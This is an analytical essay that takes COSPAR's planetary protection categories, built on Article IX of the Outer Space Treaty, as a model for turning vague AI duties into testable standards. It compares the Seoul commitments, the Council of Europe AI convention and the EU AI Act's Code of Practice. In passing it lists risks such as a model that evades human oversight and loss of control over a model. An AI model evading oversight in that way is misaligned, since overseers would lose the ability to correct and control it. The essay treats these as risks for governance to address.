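# Planetary protection categories as a model for turning treaty duties into technical AI standards

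## The treaty clause, the COSPAR policy and the AI commitments

Planetary protection is the practice of keeping Earth organisms off other worlds and possible alien organisms off Earth. Its legal basis is one sentence in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which requires states to explore space in a way that avoids the "harmful contamination" of other worlds. The treaty does not define that phrase. Over six decades, the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, has turned it into mission categories, limits on the microbes that a Mars lander may carry, and review procedures.

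Since 2024 governments and companies have taken on duties about artificial intelligence that are about as vague as the treaty clause behind planetary protection. Some have promised to say when "severe" risks become "intolerable", and others must "assess and mitigate" "systemic" risks. Somebody has to turn those words into tests that an engineer can run. People in planetary protection have already done this with the treaty clause, for long enough that the results of their choices are visible.

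### Contamination in two directions

Forward contamination is the transfer of Earth life to another world, and the main worry about it is scientific. If a lander leaves bacteria on Mars and a later mission finds bacteria there, biologists may be unable to tell whether Mars ever had life of its own. Moro-Aguilar and Tennen, in *Planetary Protection*, give this as the reason for preventing it. COSPAR (2026), in the current version of its *Policy on Planetary Protection*, also warns of false positives, in which stray material from Earth gets into a sample and looks like a discovery. A false positive could keep the sample in containment and subject every later mission to stricter rules than it needs. Dead material matters too, because scientists are also looking for the chemistry that precedes life, and organic residue from a spacecraft can confuse that search.

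COSPAR considers the chance that Earth microbes would multiply on another world "extremely low", since most known surfaces in the Solar System appear hostile to all known biology, but it accepts that there may be places where they could. Much of the policy exists because of those places, since a growing population could spread and nobody could remove it, whereas a dead cell would spoil a sample.

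Backward contamination is the transfer of alien life to Earth, most plausibly in a sample brought back by a spacecraft. Such life might harm the Earth's biosphere, but nobody has found an alien organism, so nobody can estimate from experience what one would do. COSPAR nevertheless ranks protection of the Earth as the highest planetary protection priority in Mars exploration. If a Mars sample's container seems to have failed and the ground crew cannot sterilise its contents, the policy is to abandon the sample and keep the spacecraft away from the Earth and the Moon.

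Forward contamination mostly harms researchers, including future ones, while backward contamination could harm anyone. AI commitments are closer to the rules on backward contamination, since the public bears the harm. But the spore counts for which planetary protection is best known come from the rules on forward contamination, which complicates using planetary protection as a model for AI standards.

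### Article IX and Article VI

The UN General Assembly adopted the Outer Space Treaty on 19 December 1966, and the treaty came into force on 10 October 1967, according to the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' *Status of International Agreements Relating to Activities in Outer Space* (2020). The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Outer Space Treaty* page, maintained until April 2026, lists 116 states that have ratified the treaty and 23 more that have only signed it.

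One sentence of Article IX, which the US National Academies reproduce in their history of the subject, deals with contamination. States must study and explore the Moon and other celestial bodies "so as to avoid their harmful contamination" and must also avoid "adverse changes in the environment of the Earth" that extraterrestrial matter might cause. They must adopt "appropriate measures" to these ends "where necessary". The word "shall" makes this a legal duty, but the drafters specified almost nothing about what it requires.

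"Harmful contamination" could mean harm to science, to the other world itself or to another state's activities there, and who has grounds for complaint depends on the reading. The phrase also sets no threshold. Spacecraft carry some microbes even after cleaning, so if a single living cell counted as harmful contamination, Article IX would in effect forbid landing. If only a proven infestation counted, a state would learn of its breach too late to act. A usable threshold has to lie between these extremes, but the text does not indicate where.

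The drafters gave no court, agency or committee the job of deciding when precautions are "necessary", so each state decides for itself, at least in the first instance, whether a flight to an asteroid requires any. They also didn't specify when a state must decide. It could consider the question while engineers are still designing the spacecraft and changes are cheap, or wait until the spacecraft is on the launch pad.

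"Appropriate measures" could cover a wide range of actions. A space agency might sterilise a lander, aim the spent rocket stage to miss the planet, or simply file a record of where a probe came down. COSPAR's policy includes all of these, for different missions. A mission planner could not tell from the treaty alone which one a given flight needs.

Another gap in Article IX is that its sentence on contamination covers only studies and exploration, while its first sentence covers the "exploration and use" of space. A lawyer could argue either way about whether a company mining ice on the Moon is exploring it.

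Companies are not parties to treaties, so Article VI makes states responsible for their missions. In the text published by the FAA, the American regulator of commercial launches, states bear "international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a private firm carries them out, and private missions require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". If a firm crashed a contaminated lander into Mars, the firm would not have broken the treaty but its government might have, so the government has a reason to license the mission beforehand and keep monitoring it. Again, the treaty does not specify what the supervisor must check. Moro-Aguilar and Tennen consider it a significant gap that states' own regulations do not apply COSPAR's policy to private missions.

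### COSPAR and its policy

Scientists were already worried about contamination in 1956, the year before Sputnik, when the International Astronautical Federation tried to coordinate a response, according to the National Academies' *The Goals, Rationales, and Definition of Planetary Protection* (2017). In 1958 the International Council of Scientific Unions set up a committee on the problem, which recommended a code of conduct. When the council accepted this advice, it created COSPAR to coordinate space research worldwide. NASA adopted policies for the Moon, Mars and Venus in 1963. In 1964 COSPAR produced an interim framework that limited the probability of carrying living organisms to a planet or hitting the planet by accident.

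COSPAR's first quantitative framework was already two years old when the American and Soviet governments tabled their draft treaties in June 1966, both containing the words "harmful contamination". That may be part of why the negotiators could leave the phrase undefined, though this is a guess about their motives. AI followed a similar sequence. When the UK government announced in May 2024 that AI companies would publish safety frameworks, it added "where they have not done so already", because some firms had written rules for themselves before any international text called for them. But unlike COSPAR, which launches no spacecraft, the AI companies were writing rules for their own products.

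COSPAR now maintains the policy through its Panel on Planetary Protection. The panel includes specialists in microbiology, planetary science, engineering and space law, along with people from Russian research institutes and the American, European, Chinese, Indian and Japanese space agencies. It reviews new science and recommends changes, which COSPAR's Bureau and Council then validate. According to COSPAR, the panel endorsed the 2026 version on 6 October 2025, the Bureau approved it on 7 November, and it was published in January 2026. The main change is a common set of rules for icy worlds, such as Jupiter's moon Europa. The older core of the policy sorts missions into five categories by target and type of mission. For Mars landers, it also caps the bioburden, which is the number of living microorganisms on or in the spacecraft.

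COSPAR maintains the policy as an "international voluntary and non-legally binding standard" to guide compliance with the treaty. Lawyers call such texts soft law, meaning written norms that carry an expectation of compliance but no legal obligation. The wording can mislead newcomers because the policy says that "all entities conducting space activities beyond Earth orbit must implement controls", although this "must" has no legal force of its own.

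The treaty does not mention COSPAR, and the COSPAR policy gets its force from the agencies and launching authorities that accept it. NASA and the European Space Agency have written it into their governing regulations, and every launching authority that flies interplanetary missions recognises its substance, according to Moro-Aguilar and Tennen. Following the policy is therefore good evidence that a state took "appropriate measures", and a state that departs from it would need to justify doing so, but neither settles whether the state complied with Article IX.

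### The Seoul commitments

Of the three AI commitments compared here, only the Council of Europe's convention is a treaty. Sixteen companies made the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, holds a copy of the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The commitments apply to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Each company undertakes to "set out thresholds at which severe risks" from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It also commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risks below those thresholds.

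The company decides which risks are intolerable, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, though this is clear from the rest of the text rather than from that sentence. In other respects, the companies accepted more guidance than states did in Article IX. They must explain how they set their thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations, and an outsider reading the thresholds should be able to tell whether a model has crossed one.

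Companies may express a threshold in several ways, including as a risk threshold or a capability threshold. A risk threshold is a stated level of probability and severity of harm above which the company does not accept an activity. A capability threshold is a stated ability of a model, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, that triggers extra safeguards. A capability threshold is easier to test for, through a capability evaluation, which checks whether the model can do the dangerous task. Its relation to a risk threshold is roughly that of a spore count to the probability of contaminating Mars.

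The UK government's official record, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists further signatories that joined on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese firms MiniMax and 01.ai, which brought the total to twenty. The commitments have no counterpart to Article VI, so no state is responsible for a company that breaks them. Ministers at Seoul made a separate, looser promise to develop shared risk thresholds, with proposals to discuss before the next summit, in France, as the UK government reported at the time.

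### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union and larger than it, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. The central duty is in Article 16, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024). Each party must adopt or maintain "measures for the identification, assessment, prevention and mitigation of risks" that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must be "graduated and differentiated, as appropriate", and take account of the severity and probability of harm. Testing before first use is required only "where appropriate", a style of drafting also familiar in space law.

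The AI treaty does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with rights. In planetary protection, exploratory flights are the hazard, so a research exemption would leave the rule with nothing to regulate. The exemption also matters for frontier AI, because the Seoul signatories accepted that they should assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training.

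The Convention is weaker than Article VI on private companies. A party must address the risks from private actors, but it may either apply the Convention's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records the choices of the first few parties and signatories. Norway chose to apply the principles, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU declared that it would apply the principles through its AI Act.

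The Convention is better equipped than the Outer Space Treaty was for adopting technical standards. It provides for a Conference of the Parties, which can make recommendations on interpretation and could adopt a standard if states wanted one. Its preamble refers to possible further instruments on specific issues, and each party must report within two years of joining.

As of December 2026, none of those mechanisms is operating, because the Convention, the one treaty in the comparison, does not yet bind anyone to its substantive duties. The Council of Europe describes it as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind, and it had 21 signatories by June 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada. On 23 October 2026, however, the only ratification on record was the EU's, which the Council of Europe (2026) dates to 15 May. Entry into force requires five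 ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, followed by a wait of at least three months. Even if the other four ratifications had all arrived the next day, the Convention could not take effect before 1 February 2027.

### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act is ordinary legislation, directly binding within the Union. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". The definition of systemic risk, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, is hardly more precise than the treaty's phrase "harmful contamination". It ties the risk to the models' high-impact capabilities and covers foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole".

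Unlike Article IX, the Act contains a number. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a figure that the European Commission is reviewing. This compute threshold, an amount of training computation that triggers legal duties, determines which companies have the duty but does not specify how much risk is acceptable. The duty continues after release. The European Commission's *Recital 114*, from the Act's preamble, calls for providers to assess and mitigate risks continuously. Most of COSPAR's controls on forward contamination, however, have to work before launch, since no one can clean a spacecraft on its way to Mars.

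Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, for example by demanding information or recalling a model. The details are in the 2025 Code of Practice. Its Safety and Security chapter describes practices for managing systemic risk, and the European Commission tells providers that they can rely on it to comply. In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, which made the Seoul commitments, was not on the list.

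Of these AI texts, the Code is the most similar to COSPAR's policy, since both are voluntary documents that spell out a binding duty. Following either one does not settle whether the duty has been met. The Code, in the copy at cop-reader.pages.dev, states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A provider that stays out of the Code has to demonstrate compliance by other means, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, and it has to satisfy a regulator with powers over its product. COSPAR has no such powers over a space agency that ignores its policy. However, the Code interprets the law of only one jurisdiction, while people from the American, European and Chinese space programmes all take part in COSPAR.

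### From duty to standard

The operative words have gaps in much the same places:

| Text | Harm | When the duty applies | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, Article IX | "harmful contamination" | "where necessary" | "appropriate measures" |
| Seoul commitments | "severe risks" that are "intolerable" | at thresholds each company sets | mitigate "adequately", or stop |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 16 | "impacts to human rights, democracy and the rule of law" | throughout a system's lifecycle, with research largely exempt | "graduated and differentiated" measures |
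| AI Act, Article 55 | "systemic risks" | for models presumed risky above 10^25 operations | "assess and mitigate" |

COSPAR and the space agencies filled the gaps in the first row one decision at a time, and not always in order. They had to settle what Article IX protects and who has the authority to decide that. Because they could not eliminate the risk of contamination, they had to set a tolerable probability for it. They then needed mission categories, so that a flight past Jupiter would not have to meet the requirements for a Mars lander. Nobody can measure the contamination risk directly, so they also needed a proxy that a technician could count, and for Mars they chose bacterial spores.

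Once a limit was written, someone had to approve missions against it and find a way to bind agencies and companies. Outsiders needed reports that let them check compliance, and the rules needed a procedure for revision as the science changed and commercial pressure grew. Anyone who drafts a standard from "intolerable" or "systemic" faces the same decisions and can ask, for each one, whether COSPAR's choice would work for an AI model.

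## Deciding what the duty protects and who decides

Nobody can set a limit on "harmful" contamination without first deciding who or what it would harm. The glossary in COSPAR's policy defines terms as minor as "mated surfaces" but not "harmful contamination". The term's meaning comes from the policy's two objectives. Research into chemical evolution and the origin of life "must not be compromised", and spacecraft must not endanger the Earth with what they bring back. COSPAR also prefers to limit the probability of contamination where it "could be harmful for understanding" the same scientific questions, so on other worlds the policy protects scientific research.

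What a mission must do depends on what the duty protects. Heat has altered some asteroids so much that biologists can learn little from them, so agencies may land there without limiting the bacteria on their spacecraft. Earth organisms have almost no chance of growing at the Moon's poles, but ice in the permanently shadowed craters there may hold a layered record of the Solar System's history. COSPAR therefore asks missions to the poles to list all the organic materials they carry, as Coustenis, Hedman, Doran and colleagues (2023) explain in *Planetary Protection: An International Concern and Responsibility*.

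The duty can also expire. COSPAR protects worlds such as Mars for a "period of biological exploration", during which they are to be kept clean for the search for life. Once scientists have had their chance to look, the reason for the rule is gone. The policy never covers some kinds of damage, such as a rover driving over Neil Armstrong's footprints. COSPAR explains on its panel's web page that the policy does not protect celestial bodies "for their own sake" or cover cultural heritage sites.

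COSPAR has precisely defined the harm that its own members would suffer, but it has not described harm to the Earth in anything like the same detail. To protect everyone else from exposure, it asks missions to contain or sterilise everything that might carry an alien organism. It acknowledges in its policy that a universal test for biological hazards "might not be credible" until scientists have looked for evidence of life in the samples.

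The AI commitments differ in how they define harm. The Seoul commitments let each company decide what counts as "severe". The ministers who met in Seoul gave examples in their own statement, such as a model that helps non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or one that evades human oversight. The Council of Europe's convention is meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it does not specify how an AI system might damage them. The EU's Code of Practice lists four risks that every signatory to its safety chapter must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over a model, offensive cyber capability, and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks.

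The Code's list is the closest to COSPAR's definition, because most of its items are specific enough to test. An evaluator can measure whether a model helps a novice plan a cyber attack. An equivalent test is hard to imagine for damage to democracy, which depends on how large numbers of people use the model and on the institutions around them. But the convention also covers people such as a job applicant whom a hiring system rejects because of her race, and a standard built only on the Code's four risks would not protect her.

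COSPAR's definition also has conveniences that an AI standard cannot copy. COSPAR can exempt a scientifically uninteresting asteroid because nobody loses anything if it is contaminated, but no regulator can exempt a group of people as uninteresting. An AI standard also cannot set an end date for protection, because the public will not stop needing protection from dangerous models.

### Protecting other worlds for their own sake

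Some scientists and philosophers think that COSPAR protects too little. The philosopher Lukáš Likavčan reviews their arguments in *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025). Charles Cockell and Gerda Horneck proposed "planetary parks", modelled on wilderness reserves on Earth. Their reasons include the needs of science, but also the beauty of these places, their value for teaching future generations, and an intrinsic value that does not depend on human purposes.

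Woodruff Sullivan goes further with what he calls planetocentric ethics, whose central rule is "Cause neither physical nor biological harm to any planetary body and its ecosystems". He borrows from the environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston the idea that each planet or moon is a project of nature that nobody could replicate. Sullivan thinks people lack the knowledge and wisdom to improve on such a project, and he points out that they are not good at managing ecosystems on Earth either. So he opposes terraforming Mars (re-engineering it to suit life from Earth), even if Mars is lifeless.

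Article IX gives this view some support. It refers to "their harmful contamination", where "their" means the Moon and other celestial bodies, and it does not give science as the reason. But the rest of the article counts against this view, because it sets out duties that states owe to each other. States must have "due regard to the corresponding interests" of other states, and must consult them before an activity that might interfere with those states' activities. The contamination sentence also uses the word "environment" only for the Earth, which suggests that the drafters did not mean to protect the environment of Mars.

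State practice supports the view even less. Under Sullivan's rule, a deliberate impact would be a wrong in itself, but COSPAR asks lunar missions to report where they intend to crash and does not object to the crash.

Lawyers have a more modest route to a similar result. *Beyond Planetary Protection?*, a 2021 conference paper, accepts that states have so far applied Article IX only to biological contamination, but explores whether it could be the foundation of an environmental law for space. The argument relies on reading old treaties in the light of later developments, including the 1979 Moon Agreement, whose Article 7 protects the existing balance of the Moon's environment. The argument is weakened because the United States, Russia and China never joined that agreement. The 1979 text may show how the law was developing, or that environmental protection needed a new treaty, which most spacefaring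 states then declined to join.

Likavčan has a different objection to treating space as wilderness. Samples from asteroids show that the ingredients of life form in space and move between worlds, which makes it harder to think of each planet as a sealed and separate project. He prefers to see the Solar System as a construction site, where conservation is part of building responsibly. This view would favour practical protocols over absolute prohibitions, and COSPAR's policy is already closer to a protocol.

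For now, COSPAR's policy satisfies much of what people who want Mars left alone for its own sake are asking for, since keeping the planet clean for biologists also protects any life there. Protecting Mars for science and protecting it for its own sake will require different rules when the period of biological exploration ends, or if biologists become confident that Mars has no life.

### Montgomery's narrow reading

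Laura Montgomery, an American space lawyer, thinks COSPAR's supporters read too much into the treaty. She made her case to a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Laura Montgomery* (2017) and developed it before the House of Representatives two years later. She makes several arguments, and some could hold even if others fail.

The treaty forbids "harmful" contamination. In *Testimony of Laura Montgomery*, Montgomery (2019) argues that an ordinary person might take "harmful" to mean poisonous, and that NASA chose to include microbes because it is a science agency. She calls NASA a "good steward" for doing so, but regards its policy as "one interpretation of what the treaty means but not the only interpretation". Her blog post *Planetary Protection Principles are not Required by Treaty* (2018) adds that NASA itself describes its policy only as "consistent with" Article IX.

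Montgomery also argues that the duty binds only governments. The contamination sentence in Article IX is addressed to "States Parties", while the next sentence covers activities planned by a state "or its nationals", so the drafters knew how to include private actors. Article VI does require private missions to conform to the treaty, but Montgomery reads this as requiring them to follow only the provisions that apply to them, which in her view are few. She compares a state's responsibility for its companies to one person's responsibility for another's debts, where the debtor may still drive even if the person responsible for the debts loses their driving licence.

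In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that not every treaty obligation is automatically enforceable as federal law. Montgomery thinks Article IX needs an act of Congress first, because somebody has to choose between keeping space as a scientific preserve and letting people settle it. Congress has already told NASA to work towards human habitation on Mars. People are covered in bacteria, so she concludes that a machine carrying fewer microbes than a person should not need expensive sterilisation.

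Montgomery is right that the treaty does not forbid all contamination, but COSPAR's treatment of asteroids shows that it would agree. Her alternative meaning is difficult to apply. Toxins and peanuts harm people, and in 1967 there was nobody on Mars. If "harmful" meant harmful to human health, the clause would have had almost no application until settlers arrived, yet the drafters attached it to "studies" and "exploration". Other states' research was the most obvious thing that a dirty spacecraft could damage.

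Her argument about companies has a similar weakness. If she is right, a government could license a private lander that spoiled every other country's search for life on Mars and still comply. That is hard to reconcile with "due regard" for other states' interests. The National Academies took the opposite view in their 2017 report, that the United States must prevent harmful contamination by "both government and non-governmental interplanetary missions". Coustenis and colleagues agree. *Medellín* determines which American institution may enforce a treaty at home, but it doesn't release the United States from a promise to other countries.

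International lawyers give weight to state practice after a treaty is made if it shows that the parties agree on the treaty's meaning. By 2018, according to the National Academies, every European Space Agency mission had complied with COSPAR's guidelines, as had Japanese missions, some Russian ones and India's Mars orbiter. When Russia launched its Phobos-Grunt probe in 2011, some critics alleged that it violated both the guidelines and Article IX, using the guidelines to judge compliance with the treaty. But an agency might follow COSPAR because it is prudent or because its scientists insist, without believing that the treaty compels it. NASA's careful phrase "consistent with" does not commit it to that belief. State practice makes COSPAR's reading the safe one for a government to adopt, but leaves Montgomery some room to deny that it is compulsory.

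Whether a generation of biologists should have priority over settlers on Mars is a political question that expertise in microbiology does not answer. COSPAR maintains that planetary protection goals "should not be relaxed to accommodate a human mission to Mars", though it accepts that people cannot work there in entirely closed systems. Wiener and Hamilton (2025), in *Interplanetary Risk Regulation*, describe extraction, settlement and preservation as competing visions of the future in space, each implying a different kind of regulation. In April 2018 the US House of Representatives passed a bill under which the government "shall not presume" that all of its treaty obligations also fall on private companies. The Senate had not acted on the bill when the National Academies reported later that year.

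Disputes like this one will arise over AI too. A developer could accept that it must mitigate "systemic" risks but deny that manipulation by a chatbot is one of them. Under the AI Act, the European Commission could disagree, and the EU's courts could eventually decide. The Seoul commitments have no body to settle such a dispute, and in practice Article IX has none either. As Montgomery observes, no judge has ever ruled on what its contamination clause means, and the argument has continued for half a century.

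### The scientists wrote first

COSPAR's definition of harm originated earlier than competing definitions. In 1957 the US National Academy of Sciences urged that lunar and planetary studies avoid contamination, and asked the International Council of Scientific Unions for help. A year later the biologists Joshua Lederberg and Dean Cowie warned that people were now "able to spoil certain possibilities for scientific investigations" long before they could use them. According to Coustenis and colleagues, the Ranger missions to the Moon, which began in 1961, were the first to apply the scientists' code of conduct.

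Also in 1961, the council declared that any country planning a space experiment that might damage other scientific research should send the details to the council and COSPAR. According to the National Academies, COSPAR formed a Consultative Group on Potentially Harmful Effects of Space Experiments in 1962. So scientists were using the word "harmful" to describe damage to research before any diplomat put it in a draft of the treaty.

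The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), whose legal subcommittee negotiated the treaty, annexed COSPAR's resolution of 20 May 1964 to its report for that year, so its diplomats had seen the only international standard on the subject. A delegation that wanted "harmful" to mean something else had good reason to put that in writing, though this doesn't prove that the negotiators adopted COSPAR's meaning. In 1967, the year the treaty came into force, COSPAR replaced its interim framework with a policy that lasted until 1983.

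The predecessors of COSPAR's panel and the first planetary protection standard are older than Article IX, so the article could be called a response to COSPAR as accurately as the reverse. However, COSPAR now describes its panel as the only international mechanism "set up in response to" the article.

The scientists who wrote the first standard defined harm as harm to science. Mining ministries or public health agencies would probably have defined it differently. Miners might have worried about claims and access, and doctors about astronauts. Few people had a reason to object to the scientists' definition, because for decades nearly all missions to other planets were scientific. The National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018) notes that governments accepted the cost and that no company flew a mission that needed these precautions.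 At the height of the Apollo programme, NASA received about 4 per cent of the federal budget, compared with about 0.5 per cent since the mid-1970s.

Under planetary protection, the people who paid for the rule received most of its benefits. If NASA contaminated Mars, its own biologists would be among the losers. An AI company also has reasons to avoid a catastrophe, but most of the victims would be outsiders, so its interest in preventing one is weaker than the public's.

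In AI, companies played the role that scientists played in planetary protection. Their early safety frameworks concentrated on help with weapons, cyber attacks, and models that act autonomously, and three of the four risks on the EU Code's list resemble these concerns. The companies may have identified the most serious dangers first. But discrimination, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few firms did not get the same treatment, and a company's safety team has less expertise in those harms and perhaps less reason to measure them.

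Independent experts, not the companies, drafted the Code. The European Commission appointed them to chair the process, and they took comments from about a thousand participants, including developers, academics and civil society groups. The Commission published the Code in July 2025 and endorsed it in August. Of the AI texts compared here, the Code had the drafting process most like COSPAR's.

### How COSPAR makes a rule

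A change to COSPAR's policy usually begins with outside research, such as a report from the US National Academies or new findings about a planet. The Panel on Planetary Protection can then ask a subcommittee of its experts to review the literature. The subcommittee reports to the full Panel, which decides whether to recommend a change. If COSPAR's Bureau approves the recommendation, COSPAR publishes the revised policy in its bulletin, *Space Research Today*, and informs the United Nations.

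The Panel often decides to leave the rules unchanged. After the National Academies reported on the microbial limits for Mars landers in 2021, the Panel discussed the report that October and formed a subcommittee. Its members reviewed what scientists knew about water on Mars, how lethal the surface is to microbes, and how wind might carry them. They found too little new evidence and too little agreement to justify changing the limits. According to Coustenis and colleagues, the subcommittee listed research that could justify a change, including laboratory experiments and new weather measurements on Mars, so engineers who think the limits are too strict at least know what evidence could change them.

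When the Panel revised the rest of the policy for 2024, it postponed the rules for icy worlds until it had "full consensus", including published papers and comments from other scientists. It endorsed the text only after holding public meetings about these rules in London in April 2024 and in Cologne a year later. For the Moon, the Panel used a survey of the scientific community as well as the literature.

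The Panel took its present form in 2018. COSPAR lists a chair, two vice-chairs, twelve members from space agencies and nine scientists. Under the terms of reference, the numbers of agency members and independent experts should be roughly equal. Agencies choose their own representatives, who may stay indefinitely, while the scientists serve four years and can renew once. The lack of a term limit probably favours the agencies. To compensate, COSPAR bars the chair and vice-chairs from representing any authority responsible for complying with the treaty.

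The nine scientists are "independent" only in a limited sense, since one of them works at the Chinese Academy of Space Technology, which builds spacecraft. Planetary protection is a small field, and most people who know how to sterilise spacecraft have worked for an organisation that launches them. AI has the same shortage of independent experts on a larger scale.

The Panel sits under COSPAR, an organisation of scientists whose members are national scientific institutions and international scientific unions. COSPAR's Council consists of the members' representatives, the president, and the chairs of the commissions and finance committee. The Council elects the Bureau, which has nine members. Anybody can become an associate by attending a COSPAR assembly. Governments therefore influence the policy through their space agencies on the Panel, but they don't vote on it as governments.

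COSPAR's scientists decide what the duty means in general, and a government decides whether a particular spacecraft meets it. COSPAR leaves the choice of cleaning methods to each mission's engineers and the certification of compliance to national authorities. When it rewrote the policy's chapter on reporting, COSPAR (2024) explained that the new version "seeks to limit the perception of COSPAR as a regulator". Missions now make their main argument for compliance to whoever authorises the flight.

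States have acknowledged this division of labour without formally creating it. In its 2017 report, COPUOS noted that COSPAR had long maintained the policy as a reference standard for spacefaring nations and a guide to compliance with Article IX. COPUOS works by consensus, so no member blocked the statement. But noting something is among the weakest forms of diplomatic recognition, and COPUOS did not adopt the policy or give COSPAR any authority over states. *The COSPAR Panel on Planetary Protection and the COSPAR Policy* (Hedman, Coustenis and colleagues, 2026) calls the guidelines "globally supported", which is fair as a description of the space agencies, though members of the Panel wrote the paper.

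### Candidates for COSPAR's part in AI

Several AI bodies have some of the features that matter in COSPAR's case, but none has all three: government representatives and independent experts on one panel, a text they can revise, and acceptance by all the leading countries.

The network of national AI institutes is the closest equivalent to the agency half of COSPAR's Panel. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, and in late 2025 it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have tested models together, first in several languages and then as agents that carry out tasks on their own, to find out why two laboratories can get different results from the same test. This work is useful preparation for a standard, because a limit means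 little if laboratories cannot agree on the measurement. However, the joint exercises address how to measure a capability and do not set a limit on it. China was not a founding member of the network, whereas Chinese officials and scientists sit on the Panel.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025, has the wider membership. Its forty experts serve in a personal capacity and are to produce an annual summary of the evidence that is policy-relevant but "non-prescriptive", so the panel could report that models have become better at helping people make pathogens, but it could not recommend a limit. The summary corresponds to the outside study that begins a revision in COSPAR's procedure.

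The joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 and has since added guidance on assessing an AI system's impact. The standard sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI risks, and auditors can certify a company against it. The company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the standard leaves open the same question as the Seoul commitments. A certified company could still accept too much risk, just as a space agency with an excellent management system could still send a contaminated lander to Mars.

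The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the AI Act at the Commission's request, and a draft on quality management went out for public comment in October 2025. The request covers high-risk systems, such as software for recruitment or medical devices. Providers of the most capable general models rely instead on the Code of Practice, which Article 55 allows until a harmonised European standard is published. Such a standard would have more legal force than anything COSPAR has written, because a company that followed it would be presumed to have complied with the law, but it would apply only in the EU.

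Of these bodies, the institutes' network could take on COSPAR's role with the fewest changes. It already has technical staff and government backing, but it would need independent experts with their own seats, some arrangement with China, and permission from its governments to recommend limits. That permission may be the hardest to obtain.

### Industry's place in the process

In 2018, at NASA's request, a committee of the US National Academies reviewed how planetary protection rules are made. It considered COSPAR's role and the treaty still "relevant and vital", but the policy-making process "inadequate" for the more complex missions to come. NASA's Mars 2020 and Europa Clipper projects had both struggled to negotiate feasible and affordable requirements. The committee wanted NASA to consult its mission teams and scientists at least as carefully before accepting changes to COSPAR's policy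 as it would before changing its own.

The committee criticised NASA's Office of Planetary Protection for formulating policy, implementing it and checking compliance with it. The National Academies called these "conflicting duties" and recommended that NASA finish moving the office from its science directorate to its safety organisation and bring back an independent advisory committee. Under the Seoul commitments, an AI company likewise sets the threshold, tests its own model and decides whether the result is tolerable, while also having a product to sell.

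The committee also noted that private companies lacked "any significant voice." It recommended the same rules for government and private missions to Mars, because two sets would be confusing and open to abuse. It argued that if companies had to follow the rules, they needed a way to take part in the discussion, so NASA should consider their views and support COSPAR's efforts to involve them. It also asked Congress to give an agency authority over private missions.

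NASA's science directorate then set up its own Planetary Protection Independent Review Board, following advice from the NASA Advisory Council about COSPAR. The planetary scientist Alan Stern chaired it. Stern reports in *NASA Planetary Protection Independent Review Board (PPIRB) & Report Summary Briefing* that the board worked from July to September 2019 and held four multi-day meetings. Its charter called for a "non-consensus" report, so the members did not have to agree on everything.

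Industry was much better represented on this board. Four of its eleven members came from Blue Origin, Lockheed Martin, SpaceX and the Commercial Spaceflight Federation, as reported in SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Takes Step Towards Modernizing Planetary Protection Guidelines*. The members found common ground rather than attacking the rules, and one of their main recommendations was that NASA clarify how it would exercise authority over missions that are mostly private but receive some NASA help. They also wanted NASA's planetary protection staff to keep up with new science and simplify the requirements where they could, according to the National Academies' *Assessment of the Report of NASA's Planetary Protection Independent Review Board* (2020).

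The National Academies compared the two reviews and found that both considered protection against forward and backward contamination integral to private as well as government missions, and that both emphasised international cooperation and COSPAR's part in it. This is some evidence against the fear that companies will undermine a standard if they help to write it. The evidence is limited because none of the companies was then about to land on Mars, and agreeing to a principle is easier than sterilising a spacecraft with heat.

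COSPAR has since given companies slightly more access. Its Panel has an ex officio member from COSPAR's Committee on Industry Relations, alongside others from the UN and the US National Academies. Private companies also attended the Panel's January 2026 meeting in Athens, which drew more than a hundred people. But companies still have only one representative on the Panel of twenty-seven, and no Mars operator has its own seat.

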